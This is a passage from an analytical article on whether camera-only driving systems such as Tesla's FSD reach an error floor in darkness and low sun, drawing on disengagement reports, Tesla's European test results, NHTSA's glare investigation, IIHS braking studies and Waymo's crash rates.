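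Tesla's version of this is shadow mode, in which software compares what it would have done with what the human driver did and flags the differences. Liu and Feng note that the published literature gives no details of how it works. Shadow mode can miss errors in the dark, because if the driver and the software both fail to see a pedestrian and the car happens not to hit anyone, their actions agree and the software flags nothing.

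Simulation can supply dangerous events that are too rare to wait for. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, and estimates how often it would fall below a threshold in normal traffic. A common method is to simulate dangerous conditions, for example, 1,000 times as often as they really occur and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. Liu and Feng warn that such methods can become very inefficient in complex scenes.

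Simulated images used to test or train a camera system must also be accurate. Networks that generate driving video are improving predictably. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) trained more than 200 of them and then predicted the error of one eight times larger to within 3.6%. But a network that learns from camera footage can't learn about pedestrians the camera never recorded. A physical simulator, which calculates the light from the scene to the sensor, is more useful for this. Researchers can place a pedestrian on a dark road and check whether the simulated readings show any trace of them. This helps researchers estimate the error floor, though it doesn't lower it.

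### The cost of proof

A developer also has to show that a gain is real, and the cost of showing this by driving clearly rises with each added nine of reliability. If a car causes F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−Fn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the car has to drive at least 3/F miles without a death, which statisticians call the rule of three.

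In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is below the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance.

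Each further nine of reliability multiplies these distances by ten, whatever the technology, so a car ten times as safe as human drivers would need 2.75 billion miles without a death to prove it. A large fleet makes such testing more practical. If 10,000 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 275 million miles in less than seven months. Strictly, though, the result applies only to the software that drove those miles, and developers update their software often.

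An overall figure can also hide a problem in one condition. If low sun makes up 2% of driving, a fleet must drive nearly 14 billion miles to collect 275 million in low sun. Testers can learn about injuries much sooner, because human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires only about 4 million miles. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, especially if the remaining failures happen on fast, dark roads. As of January 2026, the overall comparison was still unsettled, according to *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026).

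### Telling a floor from a slow decline

Even a developer with excellent records might struggle to tell an error floor from a slow decline. For example, two imaginary systems both start with 110 failures. One has a floor of 10 failures, and its other 100 fall with an exponent of 0.3. The other has no floor, but all its failures fall more slowly, with an exponent of 0.25.

| Training data | Failures with a floor | Failures without a floor |
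|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 110 | 110 |
| 10 times | 60 | 62 |
| 100 times | 35 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 23 | 20 |
| 10,000 times | 16 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 times | 12 | 3.5 |

With up to 100 times the data, the two are practically identical. With 1,000 times the data, chance variation still hides the difference unless the test is long enough to produce about 200 failures. Waymo's published perception study covers a 16-fold range of data, and Nvidia's camera study covers a 512-fold range. Even if a curve flattened, that wouldn't prove a floor exists, because poor labels, repetitive data or too small a network can also flatten it.

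Individual failures would be better evidence. When lidar or a thermal camera confirms that the cameras missed a pedestrian, engineers can save the cameras' raw readings and test each new network on them. If a later network finds the pedestrian, and doesn't also start finding people on empty roads, the readings contained enough information. If successive networks miss the same people despite training on many similar scenes, a floor becomes more likely. If the failures were caused by rarity, retraining should fix the old ones, and the next ones should involve something new.

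Engineers could also change the lighting without changing the network. If doubling the headlights' output extends a real car's detection distance by about a sixth, as it would for the imaginary camera, a shortage of photons probably limits that distance. If the distance barely changes, the network is more likely the cause. Brighter images also look more like daytime training images, so the test works best on a network trained on plenty of night driving at both headlight brightnesses.

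## What do disengagement records show?

Only a developer with its own cars and recordings can run tests like these. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on disengagement counts, which companies testing in California had to file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for more than a decade. In principle, outsiders could use the counts to test both claims. If each gain is harder than the last, the distance driven between disengagements should rise quickly at first and then level off. If poor visibility causes most of the remaining failures, a growing share of disengagements should happen in darkness or low sun.

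### Who filed, and what counted

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* recognised two kinds of disengagement, those where the technology failed and those where safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

The rule covered only tests of Level 3 or higher systems on California's public roads. Companies did not have to count simulation, tests in other states or driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The rule also left out Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, because it is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The main filers, such as Waymo, Zoox and Nuro, use lidar and radar as well as cameras, so even a complete and accurate record of their failures would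 be weak evidence about a camera-only system.

### Does the curve flatten?

Waymo has the longest record. It reported 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 and 75% fewer in 2016, according to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) gives the figures for 2017 and 2018. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) covers 2020, and Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* covers 2021. The latest figures are from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, published by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry. The table shows miles per disengagement in selected years.

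| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,000 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,600 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 11,000 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | – | – |
| 2021 | – | about 42,000 | 7,756 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

Between 2015 and 2020, the average distance Waymo's cars drove between disengagements grew 24-fold, which is a tenfold gain, or one more nine of reliability, about every 3.6 years. By 2025 the distance was a third shorter than in 2020. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the cars became less reliable, rather than just improving more slowly, while Waymo was building up a driverless taxi service.

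The other companies' records don't follow one pattern either. Zoox's distance grew almost eightfold in four years, although Claims Journal (2020) had earlier reported that the company doubled its testing while its disengagement rate stayed about the same. Nuro's distance fell by two thirds in a single year. Cruise had one of the better figures in 2021, but the DMV suspended its driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

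Some of the variation is chance. Zoox's 2025 figure comes from only 20 disengagements, so its long-run average could plausibly lie between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement. As a car improves, it has fewer disengagements, which makes it harder to tell whether it is still improving.

### Changing roads, definitions and permits

Developers also choose where to test, and they tend to move to harder roads as their cars improve. Suppose a car disengages once per 50,000 miles on easy roads and once per 5,000 miles on hard ones. If a tenth of its testing is on hard roads, it averages about 26,000 miles between disengagements. A year later, the car is twice as reliable on both kinds of road, but half its testing is now on hard roads. The average falls to about 18,000 miles. This pattern resembles Waymo's record after 2020, though the counts don't show whether a move to harder roads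 explains it.

Each company also decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will have a worse record than one that lets the car continue, even with identical software. California DMV's own accounts of the rule differ. In a passage that WonderHowTo quotes from Waymo's report, DMV said the definition was meant to keep companies from reporting routine disengagements. But DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering routine and precautionary disengagements too.

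The largest gap in the records is the driving that companies no longer had to report. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies together reported about 22.6 million test miles in California for the three years to November 2025. Once a developer trusted its cars enough to run them commercially, it didn't have to report those miles, so the reported disengagements came only from what it was still testing.

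Permit changes can also shift the totals abruptly. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) counts 3.27 million miles of driverless testing in the year to November 2023. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) counts 0.55 million a year later, a fall probably due in part to Cruise's departure. The figure then rose to 4.19 million.

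The reports could leave out even very visible failures. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. The State Assembly notes that the DMV knew of such stoppages only from social media and the news.

### Causes

A breakdown of causes could be more useful than the totals. According to an article on techyes.pages.dev, Waymo attributed most of its 2016 disengagements to software glitches. "Unwanted maneuvers", "perception discrepancies" and reckless behaviour by other road users accounted for dozens more.

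"Perception discrepancy" is too broad a category to use in testing for an error floor. It could cover a pedestrian whom no sensor recorded, a plastic bag that the software misclassified as a rock, or a disagreement between lidar and camera. "Software glitch" is just as broad, and the problem isn't necessarily minor. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign less than 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down. According to the State Assembly's account, the shutdown happened because a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a fault in the car's position, not because of a perception failure.

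Sorting disengagements by light would help, but an analyst would also need the miles driven in each condition. If 30% of a company's disengagements happened at night, its disengagement rate would be higher at night than by day if it drove 10% of its test miles at night, but lower if it drove half of them then.

Darkness also makes disengagement counts less reliable. As with Tesla's shadow mode, a pedestrian whom both the driver and the car miss may leave no record. A nervous driver may also take over more readily at night, even when the car is driving well. The first error lowers the night figure and the second raises it, and the counts don't show which is larger.

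### The 2026 rules

The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them that December to replace disengagement reports, and finalised them on 28 April 2026. It said it dropped the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed expanding the reports.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies testing with a driver to file a monthly list of system failures that made the driver take over. The requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day DMV finalised them. Companies must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

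Each entry must give the date, the time, and the location to within about 11 metres. The categories of cause include weather but not darkness or glare. Researchers can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and location, though, so they should be able to sort failures into day, twilight and night. With a street map, they could also look for failures on roads that faced a low sun. But the separate mileage reports give only monthly totals for each car, so outsiders won't be able to turn these counts into failure rates for day and night.

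The new definition may also exclude the failures that matter most here. It covers a "malfunction" that keeps the system from driving reliably, including degraded performance. A camera that records too few photons from a dark coat is working as designed, so it is unclear whether companies will report a takeover in that situation. The old definition would have included it if safety required the driver to act.

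A second new report, on hard braking during tests, could be more informative. It covers roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher and must include the time, the type of object that triggered the braking, and the object's distance and closing speed. If cars brake closer to pedestrians at night than during the day at the same closing speed, late detection is a likely reason. But a car that never detects a pedestrian doesn't brake for them, so the missed detection won't appear in these reports.

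### Tesla's fixed routes in Europe

In *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, Tesla published a test that sorts a camera-only system's results by weather and time of day. *Article 39* also gives fleet crash rates, but these don't separate night from day. From June to November 2025, safety drivers trained by Tesla repeatedly drove one fixed route in each of six cities: Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. The routes were about 28 to 57 kilometres long, and Tesla chose them because they had many difficult places.

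Each pass through a listed feature, such as a roundabout or a crossing, counted as one test. FSD passed unless the safety driver judged it necessary to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. Tesla lists the daytime and rain results in separate groups, which the table adds together.

| Scenario | All tests | Failures | Pass rate, all conditions | Daytime | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
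| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.22% | 99.29% | 99.42% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.66% | 99.68% | 99.79% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.51% | 97.61% | 98.01% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.94% | 94.00% | 96.00% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.03% | 99.08% | 99.25% |

Each run included more than 300 tests, so even with a 99% pass rate there were roughly three or four failures per run, 2,267 in all. If failures were independent, only 2 to 5% of runs would have had none. To finish nine runs in ten without a failure, FSD would need a pass rate of about 99.97%, or about one and a half more nines. The number of failures doesn't exactly match the number of takeovers, because one takeover at a junction with a traffic light and a crossing might count as several failures, and a takeover outside the listed features doesn't count at all.

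Tesla also reports that no safety-critical event occurred in any of the tests. That is a good result for a supervised car, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over.

Rain caused no visible harm in 21,390 tests across all six cities, but those tests come from only about 60 drives. Tests on the same drive share the same rain, traffic and driver, so together they provide much weaker evidence than 21,390 independent tests would. Drivers and other traffic may also slow down in the rain.

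*Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports pass rates of 98.8% at night, 98.5% by day and 98.2% in twilight. By weather, the rates were 98.3% in clear conditions, 98.6% in cloud, 98.9% in rain and 98.6% in fog. All of these are below the overall rate of 99.03%, which would be impossible if every test had equal weight. The lower rates may be averages across scenario types, in which a rare type counts as much as a common one.

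Alvarez doesn't say how many of the tests took place at night. If there were fewer than about 5,000, chance alone could explain a gap of 0.3 points, and the true threshold is higher because the tests are not independent. So the figures are no evidence that FSD did worse at night on these routes, but they can't rule out a modest difference.

They are also a poor guide to the situations in which darkness leads to deaths. Traffic lights produce their own light, and city streets usually have lamps. The number of crosswalk tests per run hardly changed between conditions (129 in one city, by day and in rain), so a crossing evidently counted whether or not anyone was using it. Empty crossings are easy to pass and probably more common at night. A car could score well on such a test and still fail to see a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit 55 mph road.

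Low sun has no category of its own, but tests in the clear and twilight groups are the most likely to include it. Those groups have the lowest pass rates, though the differences are too small to mean much. Tesla's manual does warn that low light, direct sun, rain and fog can significantly degrade the system's performance.

Many of the failures seem to be caused by local road features rather than low light. In daytime tests of staying out of bus lanes, FSD failed 58 of 291 in one city and none of 252 in another. In daytime tests with digital speed signs, it failed 33 of 248 in one city and none of 1,344 in another. Flickering LEDs might explain some of the sign failures. The bus lane failures seem more likely to come from misread rules or unfamiliar layouts, which more training could correct. In these places, this software evidently still had many failures to fix in good light.

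The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, warns in *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. These pass rates therefore can't substitute for the missing American ones.

### Owners' own records

Some Tesla owners log their drives and interventions on volunteer websites, which can collect far more miles than a test on six routes. The owners decide when to switch the system on, what counts as a serious intervention and which drives to upload. The system will look better than it is if they take the wheel themselves in heavy rain or low sun, because the data will leave out those conditions, and worse if they are more likely to upload drives that frightened them. More volunteers would reduce the random error but not these biases. The websites would be more useful if they recorded every drive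 automatically, including the parts that owners drove themselves.

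## What do crash records and investigations show?

Carmakers have less choice about which crashes to report than owners have about which drives to upload. A 2021 federal order, the Standing General Order, requires carmakers to tell NHTSA about certain crashes if an automated or driver-assistance system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. Four of these reports led NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's FSD performs in glare, fog and dust.

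### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. NHTSA's inquiry began on 17 October 2024 and covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) asked Tesla how many visibility warnings each car had given, how long before the crash it gave the last one, and how fast it was going at impact. Tesla replied that December but asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that a later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Most of what outsiders know about these crashes therefore comes from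 NHTSA's short summaries.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes by then, with one death and one injury. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, a third more than before, and now includes cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years.

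In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings where the warning came too late or never came. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. (NHTSA's wording leaves unclear whether any of these are among the nine.)

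Losing track of a vehicle is a different failure from never detecting it. When FSD never detected the vehicle, the images may have shown too little of it, or the network may have misread them. But if FSD lost a vehicle it had already detected, earlier frames must have shown it clearly enough. A vehicle that was in the lane a second ago is probably still there, so the software could have slowed the car on that basis even if the later frames were useless. NHTSA has not said how many crashes involved each failure.

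In 2024 NHTSA was asking whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. It now alleges that FSD fails to detect when its cameras' view has degraded and to warn the driver in time. Tesla could in principle fix that with earlier warnings, without improving what the cameras capture. A recall on these grounds would be evidence that the cameras sometimes capture too little, but it wouldn't show whether better software could have found the vehicles FSD missed in the same images.

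### Tesla's update and the missing counts

Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The company began work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

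That is a weak claim, since an earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it. The sample is also only nine crashes. Even if they were a random selection of all such crashes, the true share that the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA extends its concerns to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" in the document that opens the engineering analysis. The agency did not yet know then when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

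The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying these crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

The growth from four crashes to nine doesn't mean FSD became worse in glare or fog. Investigators found more crashes partly because they were looking for them. Owners were also using FSD much more, and mileage on Tesla's newer hardware grew about 4.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. With that much extra driving, the number of crashes could double while the rate per mile halved.

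### "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA sent Tesla another 24 questions on 2 July 2026. One concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the related emails, test records and safety assessments. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets this as turning the inquiry towards Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document is not public, and it could describe real crashes, a set of tests or one team's argument for keeping radar.

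Several of NHTSA's questions concern "direct photon count", Musk's name for using sensor data without the usual image processing. The agency asks which cars have it, how much it reduces glare, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It quotes public statements by the company, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether they are accurate.

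Another question could produce better evidence than all of these. NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sun. If Tesla gave those distances for several software versions, growth in clear conditions but not in direct sun would suggest an error floor. Growth in both would probably mean that the earlier software had failed to use information the cameras had recorded.

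Even complete answers would leave two large gaps. The first is darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, and notes that headlights may deal with ordinary darkness and wipers with ordinary rain. So the inquiry says almost nothing about a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. (The same note suggests that adjusting the exposure may deal with light shining into the camera, which is only partly true.)

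The other gap is in the mileage data. NHTSA asked for monthly totals for each driving mode, but not for miles driven in glare or fog, so it will not be able to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December NHTSA had published no reply and had announced neither a recall nor an end to the case.

FSD also has problems beyond poor visibility. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation of 2.9 million vehicles after a series of crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, according to Insurance Journal. Low sun can hide a traffic light, which may explain a few of these incidents, but many seem more likely to result from misread traffic rules and road layouts. The totals from the two investigations measure different things, so they can't show which kind of failure is more common.

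### The Arizona crash

The one death in the visibility inquiry happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. According to KQED, Arizona police say the crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023. NHTSA dates it to 28 November, possibly because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time. The sun was only about 2° above a level horizon and set about 15 minutes later.

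Carscoops reports that a 2021 Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on struck and killed Johna Story, 71, who had stopped to help people after two other vehicles collided and blocked the left lane. Police said the sun had been in the Tesla driver's eyes and did not charge the driver. They said glare had also contributed to the first collision.

Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road, according to Carscoops. Futurism reports that in the footage, which Bloomberg released, a man waves at the car and it veers left just before the impact. So either FSD or the driver seems to have detected something, but too late.

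The crash is strong evidence that low sun can make a camera and its human supervisor fail at the same moment, but much weaker evidence of what the sensor recorded. Saved video has normally been processed and compressed, so only the raw readings would show whether the sensor had detected Story and the stopped vehicles at all. NHTSA's July request covers videos and vehicle logs but does not explicitly mention raw readings.

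Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reported in July 2026 that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over the death. A trial might have made expert analysis of the recordings public. Tesla said it had changed cameras on older vehicles and was still working with regulators. If better cameras do reduce failures in low sun, the old hardware was part of the problem, and more training alone would not have fully solved it.

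### Emergency braking in the dark

The FSD inquiry does not cover ordinary darkness, so the best crash evidence on darkness comes from a simpler technology, automatic emergency braking. It brakes when a car detects an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has compared the crash records of cars with and without a version that detects pedestrians.

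In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that the systems reduced the risk of hitting a pedestrian by 27% overall. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% at dawn, dusk or night with artificial lighting. On unlit roads in the dark, she found no difference in that risk between cars with and without the system.

The first two figures are similar, which suggests that tired or drunk road users were not the main obstacle at night, since they should have made the systems do worse under street lamps too. The benefit disappeared only in the dark without street lamps, as one would expect if the cameras were getting too little light. But unlit roads also tend to be fast, and Cicchino found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more either. In some of the failures in the dark, the car may have detected the pedestrian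 but been going too fast to stop. Many of these cars also had radar, so this was not a test of cameras alone.

In 2022, IIHS added a night track test of how well cars brake for pedestrians. Only four of the first 23 models earned the top rating. At the test's higher speed, 37 mph, hard braking on a dry road takes about 16 metres, so a car doesn't need to see very far ahead to pass. Four models earned the top rating with the sensors and headlights of the time, so most of the others probably fell short because of their software or headlights, not because of a physical limit. The test doesn't show whether any of the models would detect a pedestrian at 100 metres.

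A later IIHS experiment, published in 2025, distinguishes more clearly between failures caused by low light and failures of recognition. Researchers drove three cars at 25 mph towards a dummy at night, dressing it in black, a reflective jacket or clothes with reflective strips like those road workers wear. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 each hit the dummy in more than four fifths of the runs, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda did not slow down for the dummy with reflective strips. The strips reflect more of the headlights' light back to the camera, so a lack of light can't explain that result. The software probably did not recognise a pattern of bright bands as a person, and more training examples could correct that mistake.

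Regulators have assumed that carmakers can do much better. In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires emergency braking on new cars and light trucks and includes pedestrian tests in daylight and darkness. As issued, the rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The industry's main trade group challenged it in court in January 2025.

### Crashes sorted by light

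Companies' crash reports under the Standing General Order have fields for lighting and weather, so anyone can count the reported crashes in darkness, at dusk or in rain. As with California's disengagements, though, these counts do not give rates. Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complain in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, and it was never meant for comparing companies or conditions.

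The reports are also incomplete. The two senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in federal records that list one of Tesla's systems as on, but write that the redactions limit what the public can learn from those records.

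*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compares crashes with other crashes to try to make up for the lack of mileage. It uses records of 2,100 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, and 35,133 involving human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles were safer in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times in turns.

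People often misread the first number as meaning that self-driving cars crash five times as often per mile at dusk. Ignoring the matching, a ratio of about 5.3 would arise if 18% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 4% of the human drivers' crashes happened at dawn or dusk. Part of that gap could arise because test fleets do more of their driving at those hours. Dawn and dusk are also short, so the estimate depends on few crashes, and company staff and police officers may distinguish dusk from darkness differently. Many automated test cars also had lidar and radar, and human drivers often hit them from behind. Low sun, which can come into view during a turn, remains a possible cause, but the study did not measure glare. Abdel-Aty and Ding also did not report a similar excess in full darkness, when there is the least light.

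Waymo's record has a firmer basis because the company publishes how many miles its cars drive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025, most of them Waymo employees) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. By September 2025 the company had driven 127 million miles, and the reduction in serious crashes was about 90%. Both figures for serious crashes are based on a small number of events, so the difference between them doesn't show whether Waymo was still improving.

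Kusano and colleagues sort the crashes by type, not by light, but the overall result still limits how badly the cars can do at night. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over the same miles, 50 of them in the dark, and Waymo's cars injured 8. Even if all 8 were in the dark, that would be 84% fewer than the human 50. The limit is useless for a rare condition. If human drivers would have injured only 2 of the 100 in low sun, and all 8 of Waymo's crashes happened then, Waymo's cars would have injured four times as many pedestrians as human drivers in low sun, despite injuring 92% fewer overall.

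Waymo's record shows that a driverless fleet with lidar and radar can avoid most pedestrian injuries, including at night, but it doesn't show that cameras alone could do the same.

### Are the crashes levelling off?

We need crash rates for the same system over time to tell whether camera failures in bad light are becoming harder to reduce. Tesla included such rates in evidence it prepared for European regulators. They cover North American cars with its newer Hardware 4, from January to October in both 2024 and 2025. A major crash sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. A minor crash doesn't, but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The table gives crashes per million miles with FSD on.

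| Road | Minor, 2024 | Minor, 2025 | Change | Major, 2024 | Major, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.43 | 0.40 | −6% | 0.10 | 0.12 | +17% |
| Arterial roads | 1.01 | 0.58 | −43% | 0.24 | 0.14 | −40% |
| Urban collector roads | 1.71 | 1.03 | −40% | 0.67 | 0.38 | −43% |
| Local roads | 2.52 | 1.45 | −43% | 1.04 | 0.60 | −43% |

Minor crashes fell by about 40% on all three kinds of road off the highways, and each fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Major crashes fell by similar amounts, but there were fewer of them, and only the fall on urban collector roads is statistically significant. The changes in minor and major crashes on highways are not significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 23% fall to a 14% rise in minor highway crashes, and the 2024 rate for major highway crashes is based on only 29 events.

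Highways improved less than city streets. Crash rates fell 6% on highways and 40% on urban collector roads, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 600 times. Highways also had the lowest crash rate to begin with, so the pattern fits the idea that each further gain is harder. It would also fit if Tesla's engineers had spent the year on city driving, where there was more to fix.

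Two yearly averages can't show whether the crash rate is levelling off, but Tesla also publishes quarterly counts. The rates below are minor crashes per million miles on all three kinds of non-highway road combined, with the number of crashes in brackets.

| Period | Off highways | Highways |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 1.20 (12) | 0.22 (6) |
| April–June 2024 | 1.69 (77) | 0.41 (42) |
| July–September 2024 | 1.75 (80) | 0.43 (41) |
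| October 2024 | 1.29 (42) | 0.55 (34) |
| January–March 2025 | 0.96 (143) | 0.45 (121) |
| April–June 2025 | 0.90 (170) | 0.36 (116) |
| July–September 2025 | 0.99 (258) | 0.38 (170) |
| October 2025 | 0.93 (100) | 0.44 (75) |

The 40% improvement was uneven. Off the highways, the rate dropped around the end of 2024 and then barely moved for ten months. Random variation could have obscured some further progress, but a fall of more than about 15% between the first and third quarters of 2025 is unlikely. The seasons don't explain the lack of progress, because the rate for human-driven Teslas with active safety features fell by 11% over the same months, which suggests that conditions were getting easier.

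The plateau in 2025 has several possible explanations more ordinary than an error floor. Version 13 of Tesla's software, released at the end of 2024, probably caused the drop before it, and the rate may simply have stayed level until the next major version. Identifying a floor would require several major releases in a row with smaller and smaller drops.

Even with perfect cameras, FSD could still have crashes caused by other drivers. Tesla's definition of a crash depends only on the force of the impact, so it includes cases where another driver hits the car from behind at a red light.

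Human supervision also makes the trend harder to interpret. A crash usually happens only when the software makes a mistake and the driver fails to correct it. Suppose drivers miss 1% of the software's mistakes. If the software then makes 20% fewer mistakes, but drivers relax and miss 1.25% of them, the number of crashes stays the same. Drivers may well be relaxing. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, warned Tesla in an email in the visibility inquiry's file that a new function might encourage drowsy people to turn FSD on and rely on it too much.

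Tesla's method of counting crashes also has problems. It includes a crash only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds, while the federal order uses 30 seconds, as Markey and Blumenthal point out. If a driver took over in thick dust and crashed ten seconds later, the crash would be missing from Tesla's figures. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Neither omission would create a false trend unless its size changed from year to year, but both could hide some of the crashes most relevant to camera reliability.

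The biggest obstacle is that nobody outside Tesla can separate the crashes by visibility. Tesla says it can't currently divide its fleet data directly by weather, time of day or lighting either, and that these conditions may affect where and when owners use FSD. If owners used it more on dark or wet roads during 2025, the overall crash rate could stay flat even while FSD improved in every condition.

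Tesla could fix this by classifying a random sample of its miles instead of every mile. NHTSA has already asked it for the time and exact location of each visibility crash, which are enough to calculate the height of the sun. If 2% of FSD driving happens with a low sun ahead, checking 10,000 randomly chosen miles would put that share between about 1.7% and 2.3%. Most of the uncertainty in the resulting crash rate would come from the small number of crashes.

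## What do lidar and radar add, and where do they fail?

Whether another sensor could have prevented crashes in low sun depends on whether it fails in the same conditions as the cameras. Even a reliable crash rate for low sun wouldn't show this. In darkness, lidar and radar work without street lamps or headlights because they emit their own signals. Lidar usually emits pulses of near-infrared light.

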